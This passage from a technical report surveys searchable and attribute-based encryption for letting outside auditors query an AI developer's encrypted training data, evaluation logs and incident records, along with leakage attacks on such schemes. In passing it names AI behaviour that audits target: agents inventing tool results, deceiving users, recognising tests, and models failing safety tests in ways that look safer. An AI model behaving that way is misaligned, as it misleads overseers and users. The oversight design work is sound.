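and hashes the result to get a mask for the flag and K. It stores the masked string together with g^r, then discards *r*. The token is Q^u, which only the agent can compute. Pairing the token with the stored value gives the investigator the same number:

e(Q^u, g^r) = e(Q, g)^(ur).

An intruder on the server now finds only public values, which cannot decrypt old entries. New entries are still exposed, because the server handles each one before encrypting it, and an intruder who controls the server can change what it writes. Matthew Green's lecture slides, also titled *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log*, describe a smaller leak from caching. The server saves time by storing the pairing results for keywords it has already used, and an intruder who copies the cache learns which keywords were used recently.

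Waters and colleagues chose a form of identity-based encryption that hides the name to which a message is encrypted. Many applications don't need this property, and not every form has it, but a scheme that revealed the name would disclose the keywords here.

In both versions, a token finds and decrypts entries, so an investigator can't give it to an outside host to speed up the search without letting the host read every match. Waters and colleagues describe a variant in which the server hides only the flag under each keyword and encrypts K separately with the escrow agent's public key. A host with the token could then find matching entries but not read them, and the investigator would have to go back to the agent to have them decrypted. A developer could also encrypt K with ABE, so that an auditor could find entries with the token but read only those their ABE key permits. Gopularam, Dara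 and N (2014), in *Experiments in Encrypted and Searchable Network Audit Logs*, tried identity-based and attribute-based encryption for a similar purpose, letting a third party audit network records that a customer had stored with a cloud provider.

### What the 2004 system cost

Waters and colleagues measured their second version on a 2.8 GHz Pentium IV. Adding a keyword to an entry took 180 milliseconds if the server had never used that keyword before, and 5 milliseconds if the server had cached the pairing result. Most keywords in a log recur, so the lower figure is more typical. A 100-megabyte cache could hold about 800,000 keywords, more than twice the roughly 300,000 entries in the Oxford English Dictionary.

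Searching took 81 milliseconds per entry, however many keywords the entry had, because the server used the same *r* for all of an entry's keywords and the investigator needed only one pairing per entry. At that speed, searching a million entries for one keyword would take 22.5 hours. Green complained that the paper reported little beyond these timings, leaving open whether the system was practical for a real log.

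Waters and colleagues planned to speed up searches by indexing entries in blocks. The server would collect a block of entries, then write one encrypted list per keyword, containing the number and record key of each entry that has the keyword. In Green's example of a 50-entry block, the list for "gas" contains the numbers and keys of entries 14, 20 and 27. Anyone with the token for "gas" can open that list and go straight to those entries.

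A block of 1,000 entries with ten keywords each has 10,000 keyword tests, and the basic scheme needs a separate pairing for each. If the server indexes the block and uses one *r* throughout, a search needs only one pairing for the whole block. Searching a log of a million entries would then take about 81 seconds instead of 22.5 hours. However, entries have to wait on the server until the block is full, and an intruder could read them there. The lengths of the lists also partly reveal how common each keyword is.

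### Who can write and who can search

The systems before and after the 2004 log differ mainly in who can add searchable records. *Practical Techniques for Searches on Encrypted Data* (Song, Wagner and Perrig, 2000) considers one person who stores her own documents on a server she doesn't trust. She encrypts them with a secret key, and only she can authorise a search. Song, Wagner and Perrig knew of no earlier solution to this problem.

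Their method makes every word of the text searchable, without separate keywords. The owner's software first scrambles each word in a fixed way. It then XORs the result with a mask made of two parts, a random string and a check value computed from that string with a key that depends on the word. To let the server search for "urgent", the owner sends it the scrambled form of "urgent" and the key for that word. At every position in the text, the server removes the scrambled word with XOR and uses the key to test whether the second part of what remains is the correct check value for the first. The test succeeds wherever the word is "urgent" and, very rarely, somewhere else by chance.

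This method uses only fast symmetric operations, but the server must scan all the text for each search. It also suits only data with one writer. If a thousand machines produce a developer's logs, each needs a secret key, and stealing one causes the same problem as in the first version of the audit log.

Public-key methods let anyone add encrypted records that the host can search. Boneh, Di Crescenzo and colleagues (2004), in *Public Key Encryption with keyword Search*, use email as their example. Bob encrypts a message to Alice with her public key and adds a searchable encryption of each keyword. Alice gives her mail server a token that lets it detect the keyword "urgent", so it can forward urgent messages to her pager without reading them.

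The email system uses the same mathematics as the second version of the audit log, which Waters and colleagues had developed independently, but its server's test returns only yes or no. Boneh and colleagues also gave a security proof based on a game like the one for ABE. In the game, an attacker must guess which of two chosen words an encryption contains, and can request tokens for any other words.

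Boneh and colleagues recommend their method for a few keywords per message, such as the sender's address and the words in the subject line, and not for whole files, because each keyword needs a slow public-key operation. Since anyone can encrypt a word, a server that holds a token can also try to discover the word behind it by encrypting likely guesses and checking which one the token matches.

Later schemes try to prevent such guessing and allow more complex searches. *Efficient and Expressive Public Key Authenticated Encryption with Keyword Search* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires the sender's private key for encryption, so outsiders can't test guesses. It also treats keywords as attributes and the query as the policy, as in key-policy ABE. A medical researcher can then use one token to search for "(hypertension OR diabetes) AND (age 40 OR age 50)". The design needs a second server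 inside the hospital, and this server must not collude with the cloud host.

Curtmola, Garay and colleagues (2006), in *Searchable Symmetric Encryption*, returned to secret keys but made searching much faster. The host does a constant amount of work for each document it returns, whereas the host in Song's system has to go through the entire text. Methods of this kind use an encrypted inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each term. The host can't read the terms or the lists, but a token lets it find the start of one list and decrypt that list. Curtmola and colleagues also extended the approach so that a group of people other than the owner can search.

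| System | Who can add searchable records | Who can authorise a search | What search time grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The owner of the secret key | The owner | Total length of the text |
| Waters and colleagues, shared secrets | Log servers with a secret from the agent | The escrow agent, or anyone who steals a server's secret | Number of stored keywords |
| Waters and colleagues, identity-based | Any server with the public values | The escrow agent | Number of entries, or of blocks if indexed |
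| Boneh and colleagues | Anyone with the public key | The holder of the private key | Number of stored keywords |
| Curtmola and colleagues | The owner of the secret key | The owner, who can extend searching to a group | Number of matching documents |

### Scanning ten billion documents

These differences hardly matter for a few thousand incident reports, but they are decisive for a training corpus. If a corpus has ten billion documents with ten searchable keywords each, and the host tests every keyword separately, one search takes 10^11 tests. At a millisecond per test, that is 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years on one processor core.

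The one-millisecond figure is an assumption, but it is plausible for a modern core running well-optimised software, since a pairing took 5.5 milliseconds almost two decades ago.

If all ten keywords of a document share one random value, as in the audit log, the search time falls to 116 days. A thousand cores would finish in under three hours, which might be acceptable for one search. But an auditor checking the corpus for the names of 500 publishers would need 500 searches, which would keep the thousand cores busy for about 58 days.

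With an inverted index, the size of the corpus has little effect on search time. If 2,000 documents contain a publisher's name, the host finds the start of the list and decrypts 2,000 entries. At a microsecond per entry, a cautious estimate for symmetric encryption, this takes two milliseconds. Searching for 500 publishers with a similar number of matches would take about a second.

Most of the work comes earlier, when the developer builds the index. With ten keywords per document, the index has 10^11 entries, which fill 1.6 terabytes at 16 bytes each. Indexing every distinct word, at 300 per typical document, would increase that to 48 terabytes, which is not a lot for a company that already stores the corpus. Public-key encryption is slow at this stage too. At the 2004 system's faster rate of 5 milliseconds per keyword, a single core would take about 16 years to encrypt 10^11 keywords.

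An index is also harder to change than a set of separately encrypted records. If the owner adds a document and updates only the lists for the words in it, the host learns that the document contains none of the words whose lists stayed the same. Song and colleagues note that hiding this requires updating much of the index each time, and they recommend indexes for data that people mostly read and rarely change.

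A finished training corpus fits that description well because it has one owner, who can build the index once with a secret key. Logs grow constantly and come from many machines, so they better suit the public-key method with an index for each block. A developer with both kinds of record would probably need two systems. Cai and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap between the two methods by encrypting incoming records with a public key and having the host later build an inverted index from them.

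In both cases, someone has to choose the keywords in advance unless the system indexes every word. Green raises this as an open problem for encrypted logs and asks what happens if the keywords are wrong or the person choosing them is dishonest. An auditor with a valid token for "tool: browser" will find nothing if the logging software recorded the browser under another name.

### What commercial databases support

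Companies no longer have to build searchable encryption themselves. MongoDB, a widely used database, offers Queryable Encryption, which encrypts chosen fields of a record on the customer's side and lets the database search them. The feature maintains an index of the encrypted fields, which, according to MongoDB's *Encrypted Collections*, takes up extra storage and adds writes whenever a customer inserts or changes a record.

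The customer decides which kinds of search each field allows. MongoDB's *Supported Operations for Queryable Encryption* lists equality searches for most kinds of data and range searches for dates and numbers. Version 9.0, which MongoDB (2026) released on 29 September, added full support for text searches by prefix, suffix or substring. A developer could encrypt its incident records and still find those for model P, dated 3 or 4 July, whose summary contains "browser". If the customer chooses no search type for a field, the field is still encrypted, but the database cannot search it.

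Other limits would affect audits more. As of April 2026, the database could not compare two encrypted fields, so an auditor looking for cherry-picked results could not search for every test run whose logged score differs from the published one. It also did not accept regular expressions, which describe patterns such as "any email address". It could not automatically encrypt fields inside a list of sub-records. Developers would naturally store an agent's transcript as such a list, with one sub-record per step, so they would have to split it up. Version 9.0 also has internal limits on substring queries that customers cannot override.

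MongoDB's design assumes that the customer's own staff or software will do the searching. The program that sends the query also decrypts the results, so it needs the keys. None of the listed search types offers anything like the 2004 audit log's token, which an escrow agent can give an outsider to search for one term. An auditor would have to obtain keys to whole fields or send questions through the developer's software. MongoDB also guarantees security only against attackers who steal a copy of the database, not against those who can see the queries as well, as a host that runs the searches can.

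Software upgrades can make encrypted records unsearchable, which is a problem for records kept for later investigations. MongoDB 9.0 can decrypt text fields that customers encrypted for the trial version of substring search, but it cannot search them. To make them searchable again, the customer has to decrypt the records, save them and encrypt them again. MongoDB had warned that the feature was a preview, but a similar change could affect any archive meant to last for years. Somebody would still need to have the keys, and the records would be readable on at least one machine during the conversion.

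## Which questions can a combined system answer about training data, logs and incidents?

An outside auditor has to find the relevant records and then open only those within their assignment. Searchable encryption helps with the first task and attribute-based encryption (ABE) with the second, but the two conflict because access control gives different records different keys, while a search needs something that all the records share so that one query can match any of them.

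### A test in a document database

Almarwani and colleagues took the most direct approach, encrypting the contents of a MongoDB database with ciphertext-policy ABE and running ordinary queries on it from a desktop computer. The database held 100 documents, each with a name, a salary and a credit card number. They ran two queries 15 times each and compared the average times under ABE, AES (the standard symmetric cipher) and no encryption.

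| Query | Unencrypted | AES | ABE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch all documents | 0.47 ms | 31.86 ms | 40.93 ms |
| Find documents with the name "Alice" | 3.93 ms | 34.72 ms | 45.41 ms |

For the equality query, AES took almost nine times as long as no encryption, and ABE took 31% longer than AES. Both encrypted versions took slightly longer to find the documents naming Alice than to fetch every document. If the host had searched the ciphertexts and returned only the matches, the client would have had less to decrypt, and the search should have been faster unless most of the documents named Alice. The test's 100 documents are too few to show how the times would grow with a real log.

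Almarwani and colleagues conclude that their ABE reveals equal values. If two employees had the same salary, the encrypted salaries would be identical, and the host could match them without a key. They attribute this to the initialisation vector, which their software always sets to zero. The cipher mixes this starting value into the first block of a message, and changing it each time makes the same message encrypt differently.

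A fixed initialisation vector can't by itself make the same value produce equal ciphertexts in different records. Hybrid encryption gives each record a fresh random symmetric key, so "Alice" encrypts differently in each record even if the initialisation vector is always zero. Equal ciphertexts appear only if the software also uses the same key for several records.

ABE added about 9 milliseconds to fetching 100 documents, or 0.09 milliseconds per document. In tests by Bethencourt and colleagues, a single pairing took 5.5 milliseconds, and ABE decryption needs several. The client therefore probably did not run a separate ABE decryption for each document. Either the documents shared a key, or the measurement ended before the client had decrypted them all.

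A shared key makes equality searches possible but defeats the access policy, because anyone who recovers the key from one document can open all the others encrypted with it. Using a fresh key for each document preserves the policy but prevents the host from searching for a value such as "Alice". Almarwani and colleagues suggest a random initialisation vector to stop the leak, but that would also prevent equality searches on the ciphertext.

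### One copy for reading, another for matching

The database system DBMask avoids this conflict by storing each value more than once. *DBMask* (Nabeel, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2013) encrypts every cell of a table twice, once for reading and once for matching. A longer paper with the same title (Sarfraz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2016) adds copies for joining tables and calculating sums.

Group keys enforce the access policy on the reading copy. The data owner rewrites each policy as a list of alternatives. For example, "level above 3 AND (doctor OR nurse)" becomes one group of doctors above level 3 and another of nurses above level 3. Each group has a key, and a cell that several groups may read gets a master key that any of them can derive. Users hold secrets for their attributes and combine them with public information on the server to rebuild their group's key. This method isn't ABE, although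 both use Shamir's secret sharing.

Suppose a senior doctor wants all asthma patients over 35, sorted by age:

1. The doctor logs in to a proxy, a server that the data owner runs, and sends it the query in plain text.
2. The proxy works out the doctor's groups. It replaces "asthma" with a search token and 35 with an encrypted value, and adds a condition that selects only cells labelled with those groups.
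3. The host runs the rewritten query on the matching copies and returns the reading copies of the results.
4. The proxy derives the keys, decrypts the results, finishes any work the host couldn't do and sends the doctor the answer.

What the host can do depends on how the owner encrypted the matching copies. In the fast setting, encrypted ages keep the order of the real ages, so the host can filter and sort them. In the more secure setting, the host can only search for "asthma", and the proxy has to filter and sort the ages after decryption.

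Sarfraz and colleagues tested the fast setting on TPC-H, a standard set of complex business queries. The queries took 1.73 times as long as on an unencrypted database, and the data took up 3.9 times as much space. When the host also calculated sums, these figures rose to 2.34 times and 5.7 times. On a smaller scientific database, setting permissions for each row cut requests per second by 36%, and setting them for each cell cut them by 79%. It would therefore be better for an AI developer to put sensitive fields, such as user details, in a separate table than to give every cell its own policy.

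The proxy is the weak point in an audit because it handles every question and answer in plain text and belongs to the data owner. A developer that ran the proxy would know what an auditor was looking for. An independent organisation could run it instead, but would then see the records.

### Putting the access policy in the search

In DBMask, an honest host leaves out cells that the user may not read because the proxy's query includes that condition. Zheng, Xu and Ateniese (2013), in *VABKS*, build the condition into the search token itself, a method called attribute-based keyword search:

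1. The attribute authority gives each user a key that reflects their credentials.
2. The data owner encrypts each record's keywords under an access policy.
3. The user combines their key with a keyword to make a search token, without asking anyone for approval.
4. The host tests the token against the encrypted keywords. The test succeeds only if the keyword matches and the user's credentials satisfy the policy.
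5. The host returns the matches with evidence that it searched correctly.

In a combined system, if one auditor is allowed to see incident records and another is allowed to see evaluation logs, both can search for "browser" and each will find only matching records they are allowed to see. In the 2004 audit log, both would receive the same token and find every entry with that keyword.

The 2004 escrow agent also had to approve each search term. Here, auditors choose their own terms, so neither the developer nor the authority needs to learn them. But nobody can restrict an auditor to terms that concern the case. This matters little if the auditor may read the records anyway, but it is a serious problem if the auditor is supposed to open only those that match an approved term.

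The method finds records but doesn't decrypt them. A developer would encrypt the records themselves with ABE, using the same policy.

### Putting the question in the key

A key can also encode a whole query, so that it decrypts only the records that match. Trombetta, Persiano and Braghin (2014), in *Answering queries using pairings*, built such a system for database tables. An auditor might receive a key for "model P AND tool error" that decrypts only rows with both values, so the same key both finds the rows and gives the auditor access to them.

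The system uses a form of ABE called hidden vector encryption. The data owner encrypts each cell with its own symmetric key, then encrypts that key under all the values in the row and the cell's column number. The query key lists the values to look for, with wildcards for columns that don't matter, and names the column to return. An auditor could therefore see the date and status of matching runs but not the transcripts.

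To decrypt, the reader pairs each part of the key with the matching part of the row. If the row contains *x* in a column and the key asks for *y*, the exponent of the result is

d·w·(x − y) + w₀·s.

*d* and *s* are random values in the key, and *w* and w₀ are random values in the row. If *x* equals *y*, the first term is zero and only w₀·s remains. One more part of the key contributes w₀·s₀ + z, where *z* is the exponent of the mask that hides the symmetric key. The authority chooses s₀ so that s₀ and all the *s* values add up to zero. If every column matches, the exponents therefore add up to *z*, and the reader can remove the mask.

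This small example again uses arithmetic modulo 11. The number 4 stands for "model P" and 7 for "tool error". The row has w₀ = 2 and z = 6, and the key's shares are 3, 5 and s₀ = 3, which add up to 11, or 0 modulo 11. If the row contains both values, the model column gives 2·3 = 6, the status column gives 2·5 = 10 and the last part gives 2·3 + 6 = 12. Their sum is 28, or 6 modulo 11, which equals z. If the row's status is 8 instead of 7, and d·w is 4 in that column, the sum is 32, or 10 modulo 11, and the mask stays in place.

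As in key-policy ABE, data owners don't need to know in advance who will query the data or what they will ask. They can also issue "parametric" keys, which fix the columns but let the reader fill in the values. An auditor with a parametric key could search a column of company names without telling the developer which company they were looking for. But such a key offers little protection for a column with few possible values. If the status of a run is always one of five words, the auditor can try all five and open every row.

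The reader's software, or a trusted query processor, must try the key on every row. Trombetta and colleagues count nine pairings per row for a query with two conditions that returns one column. If each pairing takes a millisecond, one processor core would need 45 seconds for 5,000 incident records, 2.5 hours for a million log entries and 2.9 years for ten billion training documents.

The largest table tested was under a megabyte, and encryption made it roughly 5.5 times larger. The scheme hides the values in the rows but doesn't guarantee that a key hides the question it contains. The paper leaves joins and totals for later work.

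### Checking rules across an outsourced log

Many audit questions involve several tables at once. Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues built Eunomia to check outsourced logs against US privacy laws for health care and finance (*Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases*, 2015). One of their rules allows only doctors to open a patient's prescriptions. To check it, the host must look up each name from the access log in a table of staff roles, an operation called a join.

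In the faster version of Eunomia, the company works out from the rules which columns the host will need to compare. It encrypts those columns with the same key, using a method that gives equal values equal ciphertexts. The host can then compare names without being able to read them, and it returns any violations encrypted for the company to decrypt.

If the company doesn't know the rules in advance, it can use the slower version, which gives each column its own key and stores a keyed hash beside each encrypted value. To compare a column with key k₁ and one with key k₂, the host needs the conversion token k₂/k₁. Multiplying a hash by this token replaces k₁ with k₂:

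(v·k₁)·(k₂/k₁) = v·k₂,

where *v* stands for the scrambled value. The calculation takes place on an elliptic curve, so the host doesn't learn *v* or either key. The company can issue tokens for new pairs of columns at any time without encrypting the log again.

Some rules have time limits, such as one that lets billing staff open an outpatient's record only if the patient visited within the past month. To enforce these rules, Eunomia takes every encrypted timestamp, plus a copy of each shifted by the rule's period, and stores each one's rank in the combined chronological order. The host compares the ranks without seeing the dates.

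Chowdhury and colleagues tested both versions on artificial logs with 2,000 to 14,000 privacy-sensitive actions. Checking took 3% to 9% longer than on an unencrypted log when they knew before encryption which columns they would join, and 63% to 406% longer when they didn't. The largest log grew from 17 megabytes to 67.3 megabytes in the faster version and to 267 megabytes in the slower one.

An AI auditor could use a rule of this kind to look for cherry-picked results: "Every run of the cyberattack test in the 30 days before a release must appear in the published results with the same score." Unlike MongoDB's encrypted queries, Eunomia could check this rule, and it would add little overhead if the developer had expected the comparison. An outside investigation is more likely to need a comparison that nobody expected, so it is safer to plan for the higher overhead, though even a fivefold slowdown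 is tolerable for a query that runs once.

If a rule refers to a missing table or needs human judgment, Eunomia returns the part it couldn't check. This would help an auditor tell an unanswered question from a clean result.

But Eunomia has no access policy for readers. It is designed for a company that audits itself and decrypts its own results. The slower version could probably support outside auditors, since it already stores each hash with a separate encrypted value for reading. A developer could encrypt that value with ABE and leave the hash unchanged.

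### What can run on ciphertext

Most types of question have some encrypted solution, provided that the developer prepares for them before uploading the records.

| Type of question | Can the host run it on ciphertext? | What the developer must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Yes | A searchable copy of the word or field, with consistent spelling |
| Range of dates or numbers | Yes | Binary digits as labels, or a copy whose ciphertexts keep their order |
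| AND/OR | Yes, though some systems allow only AND | A searchable copy of every field involved |
| Join | Yes | The same key for both columns, or hashes that a token can convert |
| Count | Yes | The same as for the matching; sums need another encrypted copy |
| Pattern match | Partly: prefixes, suffixes and substrings | An index of word fragments |
| Similarity of meaning | Yes, approximately and at high cost | A numerical representation of every passage |
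| Free reading by a language model | Not at a useful speed | A key with which someone can decrypt the records first |

No single system described here covers every row that allows ciphertext. DBMask comes close for ordinary database work, but it couldn't run two of the 22 TPC-H queries because its keyword search can't match two or more patterns at once.

### One question for each store

**Training corpus.** An evaluator would want to know whether any document contains 13 consecutive words from a question in benchmark B, because a model that has seen the questions in training may score well from memory. To make this search possible, the developer has to index sequences of words as well as single words. A document of 500 words contains 488 overlapping sequences of 13 words, so ten billion such documents contain about 4.9 trillion. At 16 bytes each, the index would take up about 78 terabytes.

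The developer could index only one sequence in ten, chosen by a fixed public rule, which reduces the index to 7.8 terabytes. A 50-word question has 38 sequences. If the rule selects sequences roughly at random, it has a 98% chance of picking at least one of them, so the search would still find nearly all complete copies.

The fast indexes that suit a corpus of this size use a secret key. If the developer holds that key and makes the search tokens, it sees the benchmark questions. This does no harm for a public benchmark, but an auditor with a secret set of test questions would reveal them to the company being tested. A protocol called an oblivious pseudorandom function would avoid this by letting the developer apply its key to the auditor's text without seeing the text, but it would have to be added to the systems described here.

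The search misses paraphrases and translations. If a web page changes "A train leaves Boston at 60 miles per hour" to "A train departs from Boston at 60 mph" and rewords the rest of the problem in the same way, no run of 13 words matches the original. An empty result therefore rules out verbatim copies but not other contamination.

An auditor searching evaluation logs might ask which runs of the cyberattack test in July 2026 ended in a tool error, because a model that fails the test when its tools break can look safer than it is. The formula for this query is "test: cyberattack AND month: July 2026 AND final status: tool error". It needs three searchable fields, and most of the systems above could answer it.

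The answer can only be as accurate as the status field. If a browser tool returns an empty page without an error code and the agent invents the page's contents, the log records the run as "completed", so the search misses it.

Logs may have no field for behaviour such as deceiving a user or recognising a test. The developer could have a language model read each transcript before encryption and attach labels like "invented tool result". These labels would cover only behaviour that somebody had thought of by then, and the auditor would have to rely on the developer's labelling.

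**Incident records.** "Which incidents involved model P?" Incident reports often name a product instead of a model, and a product may switch models several times a year. The query therefore has to join the incidents to a table of deployments:

incident(product, time) AND deployment(product, model P, start, end) AND start ≤ time ≤ end.

Eunomia supports each part of this query. The developer must write product names the same way in both tables and encrypt the times so that the host can compare them. With a few thousand incidents, speed is not a concern.

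The search would still miss a report where the only description of the model is "the assistant in my email". It would also miss an incident in which model P ran in the background to assist another model, unless the deployment table lists both models. Because the collection is small, the auditor could ask for a key to all the incidents from that period and read them, which wouldn't be feasible for a corpus of ten billion documents.

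### Searching by meaning

Similarity search can find paraphrases that exact search misses. A neural network called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The auditor's software converts a benchmark question into a vector in the same way and requests, say, the 20 nearest vectors from the host.

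Comparing a question with every vector is slow even without encryption. Ten billion vectors of a thousand numbers require about 10^13 multiplications per question. Most services therefore use an index to narrow the search to likely candidates, according to *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026). The index makes the search approximate. It is also awkward to encrypt, because the choice of candidates depends on the data. All five encrypted schemes in the benchmark use an index that sorts the vectors into clusters, so that each question requires searching only a few clusters. Two of the schemes hide the question from the server but reveal which clusters are searched.

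Recent research has considerably reduced the computation that encrypted search needs. *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026) describes searches over 1.39 billion vectors with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate on data it can't decrypt. The search narrows the candidates in stages, so it compares each question with only about 65,000 to 110,000 vectors, fewer than one in 12,000. This makes searching a corpus of billions of documents feasible. However, the paper's stated aim is to hide the question from the server, and a developer also needs to hide the corpus.

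Other designs protect the stored vectors as well. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (2025) presents a form of encryption that lets the server determine which of two encrypted vectors is closer to the question. With an ordinary cipher, the user would have to download a batch of candidates and decrypt them to compare them. *Privacy-Preserving Product-Quantized Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Framework for Large-scale Datasets* (2026) combines homomorphic encryption with a trusted execution environment, because earlier methods needed an extreme amount of computation at large scale. Encrypted vector search still leaks information, and *More Than You Expect!* (2026) is about exploiting those leaks.

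The developer must compute the vectors before encryption, and every later query must use the same embedding model. One vector per document isn't enough, because a single benchmark question in a long page barely changes the page's vector. If each document is split into five passages, with one vector per passage and a thousand four-byte numbers per vector, ten billion documents need 200 terabytes before any overhead from encryption.

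The host returns the 20 passages nearest to a question whether or not the corpus contains a copy of it, so someone has to read them to distinguish a reworded copy from a different question on the same topic. An ordinary ABE key can't grant access to "the 20 passages nearest to question 12", because nobody could have attached that label in advance. Each passage would need its own identifying number as a label, and the authority would have to issue a new key after every search.

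### When someone has to read the records

Some questions, such as whether an agent misled its user, have no useful search term, so a person or a language model has to read the transcript. In principle, a language model could process the encrypted text using fully homomorphic encryption. But a model with ten billion parameters performs roughly ten billion multiplications for each word or part of a word it reads. That is about 90 times the 110 million needed for an entire similarity search over 110,000 vectors of a thousand numbers each, and a transcript can run to tens of thousands of words.

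In practice, someone has to decrypt the transcripts first, and ABE limits which ones they can decrypt. If the behaviour shows up in the labels, for example as an alarm from a monitor, the auditor's key can be limited to transcripts with those labels. Otherwise, an auditor who wants to find every case needs a key to all the transcripts.

An auditor who only needs to know whether the behaviour occurs at all needs far fewer transcripts. The developer could label each transcript with a random number from 1 to 1,000 when encrypting it. A key for three of those numbers would then open about 3,000 transcripts out of a million. If one transcript in 1,000 shows the behaviour, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one that does, as long as the developer can't control which transcripts share a number.

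## What does the host learn from encrypted records and searches?

A host can't decrypt the records it stores, but it sees every ciphertext, every search token and every record it returns. Leakage is whatever it can infer from these. A search can avoid nearly all leakage if the host processes the whole store for each query, but *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020) describes this as impractical for collections of any real interest. Faster methods usually have a proof that the host learns nothing beyond a stated list of leaks, but the proof doesn't cover what the host can work out from that list.

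| Leak | What the host sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Two stored values are the same | Eunomia's faster version, in which the host compares names |
| Order | One stored value is larger than another | DBMask's fast setting, in which the host sorts ages |
| Repeated queries | Two searches are for the same term | Any scheme in which a term always has the same token |
| Access pattern | Which records match a search | Most inverted indexes |
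| Volume | How many records match, or how large they are | Almost every scheme |

A thief who copies the disk once can exploit any equality or order that the stored data reveals. The other leaks appear only during searches, which a host can watch for years. MongoDB's Queryable Encryption protects only against the one-time copy, and MongoDB warns that range queries are especially vulnerable to an attacker who has even a few query logs as well as the copy.

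### Identifying a search term by counting

Suppose a host has obtained copies of 1,000 incident reports that a developer also keeps in the encrypted store. For each of five words, the host counts how many reports contain it and how many contain both it and "browser".

| Word | Reports with the word | Reports with the word and "browser" |
|---|---|---|
| browser | 412 | 412 |
| email | 230 | 95 |
| phishing | 37 | 30 |
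| malware | 37 | 4 |
| pathogen | 6 | 1 |

An auditor then runs three searches, which match 412, 37 and 6 records. The first must be for "browser" and the last for "pathogen". The second could be for "phishing" or "malware", but 30 of its 37 results also matched the search for "browser", so the word is "phishing".

This is the count attack, which Cash, Grubbs, Perry and Ristenpart published in 2015. If the host had copies of only some of the reports, it would have to estimate the counts and would make more mistakes. But each correct guess would also reveal something about reports the host had never seen.

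### Columns that keep equality or order

In *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases* (2015), Naveed, Kamara and Wright measured what an attacker can recover from stored columns without seeing any searches. They encrypted patient data from US hospitals and tried to recover it using public statistics.

If a column's ciphertexts show which entries are equal, the attacker can match the most common ciphertext to the most common value in the statistics, and so on down the ranking. In at least 99% of the 200 largest hospitals, this revealed every patient's mortality risk and whether the patient had died. If the ciphertexts also show the order of the entries and every possible value occurs in the column, the attacker only needs to sort them, because the smallest ciphertext must stand for the smallest value. Sorting revealed every patient's month of admission in at least 90%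 of those hospitals.

Incident records have columns like these, such as a severity score from 1 to 5 or the month of the event. If a developer encrypts them in a way that preserves their order, the host can read them almost as if they were plain text. A column of long, unique identifiers is much safer because no value is more common than another.

### Attacks on keyword searches

To work out which keywords a user is searching for, the host has to combine what it knows about the documents with the results it returns. Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu (2012) started this line of research with *Access Pattern disclosure on Searchable Encryption*. They simulated a user searching 30,109 emails from the energy company Enron for 150 of the 1,500 most common words. The attacker saw which emails matched each search and had a table of how often each pair of words occurs in the same email. A program looked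 for the assignment of words to searches that best fitted the table. It identified nearly 80% of the searched words, even when the attacker knew none of them beforehand.

This result depended on a very good table, because Islam and colleagues had not kept the attacker's data separate from the emails under attack. When Cash and colleagues repeated the test with independent data, the attack identified no searches at all, according to Blackstone and colleagues. It worked reasonably well only if the attacker had at least 95% of the user's own documents. The count attack needed less, but still a great deal:

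| Attack | Documents the attacker has | Searches identified |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | 70% | 5% |
| Count attack, first version | 75% | 0% |
| Count attack, first version | 80% | 40% |
| Count attack, later version | 75% | 40% |

Neither method identified any word that occurs in fewer than 20 emails, even when the attacker had all the emails. These methods are therefore less likely to reveal an auditor's search for the name of a small company than a search for a common word such as "browser".

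Blackstone and colleagues then designed attacks that need far fewer documents. Suppose the host has 50 of the 1,000 incident reports, knows which ciphertexts they correspond to, and finds "phishing" in three of them. Any search that doesn't return all three can't be for "phishing". Repeating this test for every word and search rules out most of the candidate words for each search. When the searches were for common words, knowing 5% of the documents was enough to identify at least a fifth of the searches. For rarer words, the attacker needed to know at least half of the documents.

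In *Practical Passive Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Symmetric Searchable Encryption*, Giraud, Anzala-Yamajako and colleagues (2017) also assume the attacker has only a small sample. They attack schemes that leak the same information as commercial cloud products.

### Rebuilding a column from range searches

Range searches can reveal a column's values to a host that knows nothing about the data. Kellaris, Kollios and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Generic Attacks on Secure Outsourced Databases*. The host needs to know only how people choose their queries, and the attack assumes that they are equally likely to search any range.

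On a severity scale from 1 to 5, there are 15 possible search ranges, from "1 to 1" to "1 to 5". A record with severity 3 falls in nine of them, one with severity 2 or 4 in eight, and one with severity 1 or 5 in five. After enough searches, the host can tell these groups apart by how often each record comes back. To separate 1 from 5, it checks which records come back together. Two records with severity 1 always come back together, but a 1 and a 5 do so only when the search range is "1 to 5". The host is left with two possible sets of severities, the true one and one with the scale reversed. It could usually choose between them by assuming that minor incidents are more common than severe ones.

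For a column with *N* possible values, the attack takes about N⁴ searches. This comes to 625 searches for the severity scale, about 21,000 for the months of a year and about 18 billion for the days of a year. Auditors will never run billions of date searches, but a monitoring tool that automatically checks severity could run 625 in a day.

Kellaris and colleagues also give a version of their attack in which the host sees only how many records each search returns. The host tallies how many ranges return each possible number of records, turns the tallies into a polynomial and factors it to recover the column. This worked on all the real datasets they tried, which had a few thousand records on average. *Pump Up the Volume* (2018) improves on this with an attack that also uses only the number of results but assumes nothing about the data or how queries are chosen.

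### Attacks on current products and vector search

MongoDB became the first widely used database with built-in searchable encryption when it released Queryable Encryption in June 2022. In *Security Analysis of MongoDB Queryable Encryption*, Gui, Paterson and Tang (2023) found that the encryption's interaction with MongoDB's existing logging system can expose both queries and data to an attacker who has the logs. A thief who copies a server's disk may well get its logs too, so protection against thieves depends on the logs as well as the encryption scheme.

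*More Than You Expect!* presents an attack called SAGE, which exploits a leak specific to similarity search. Records that often come back together are probably about the same subject. The host scores each pair of records by dividing the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned at least one. If two transcripts appeared together in two searches and one appeared without the other in a third, their score is 2/3. The host then groups records that have high scores with each other.

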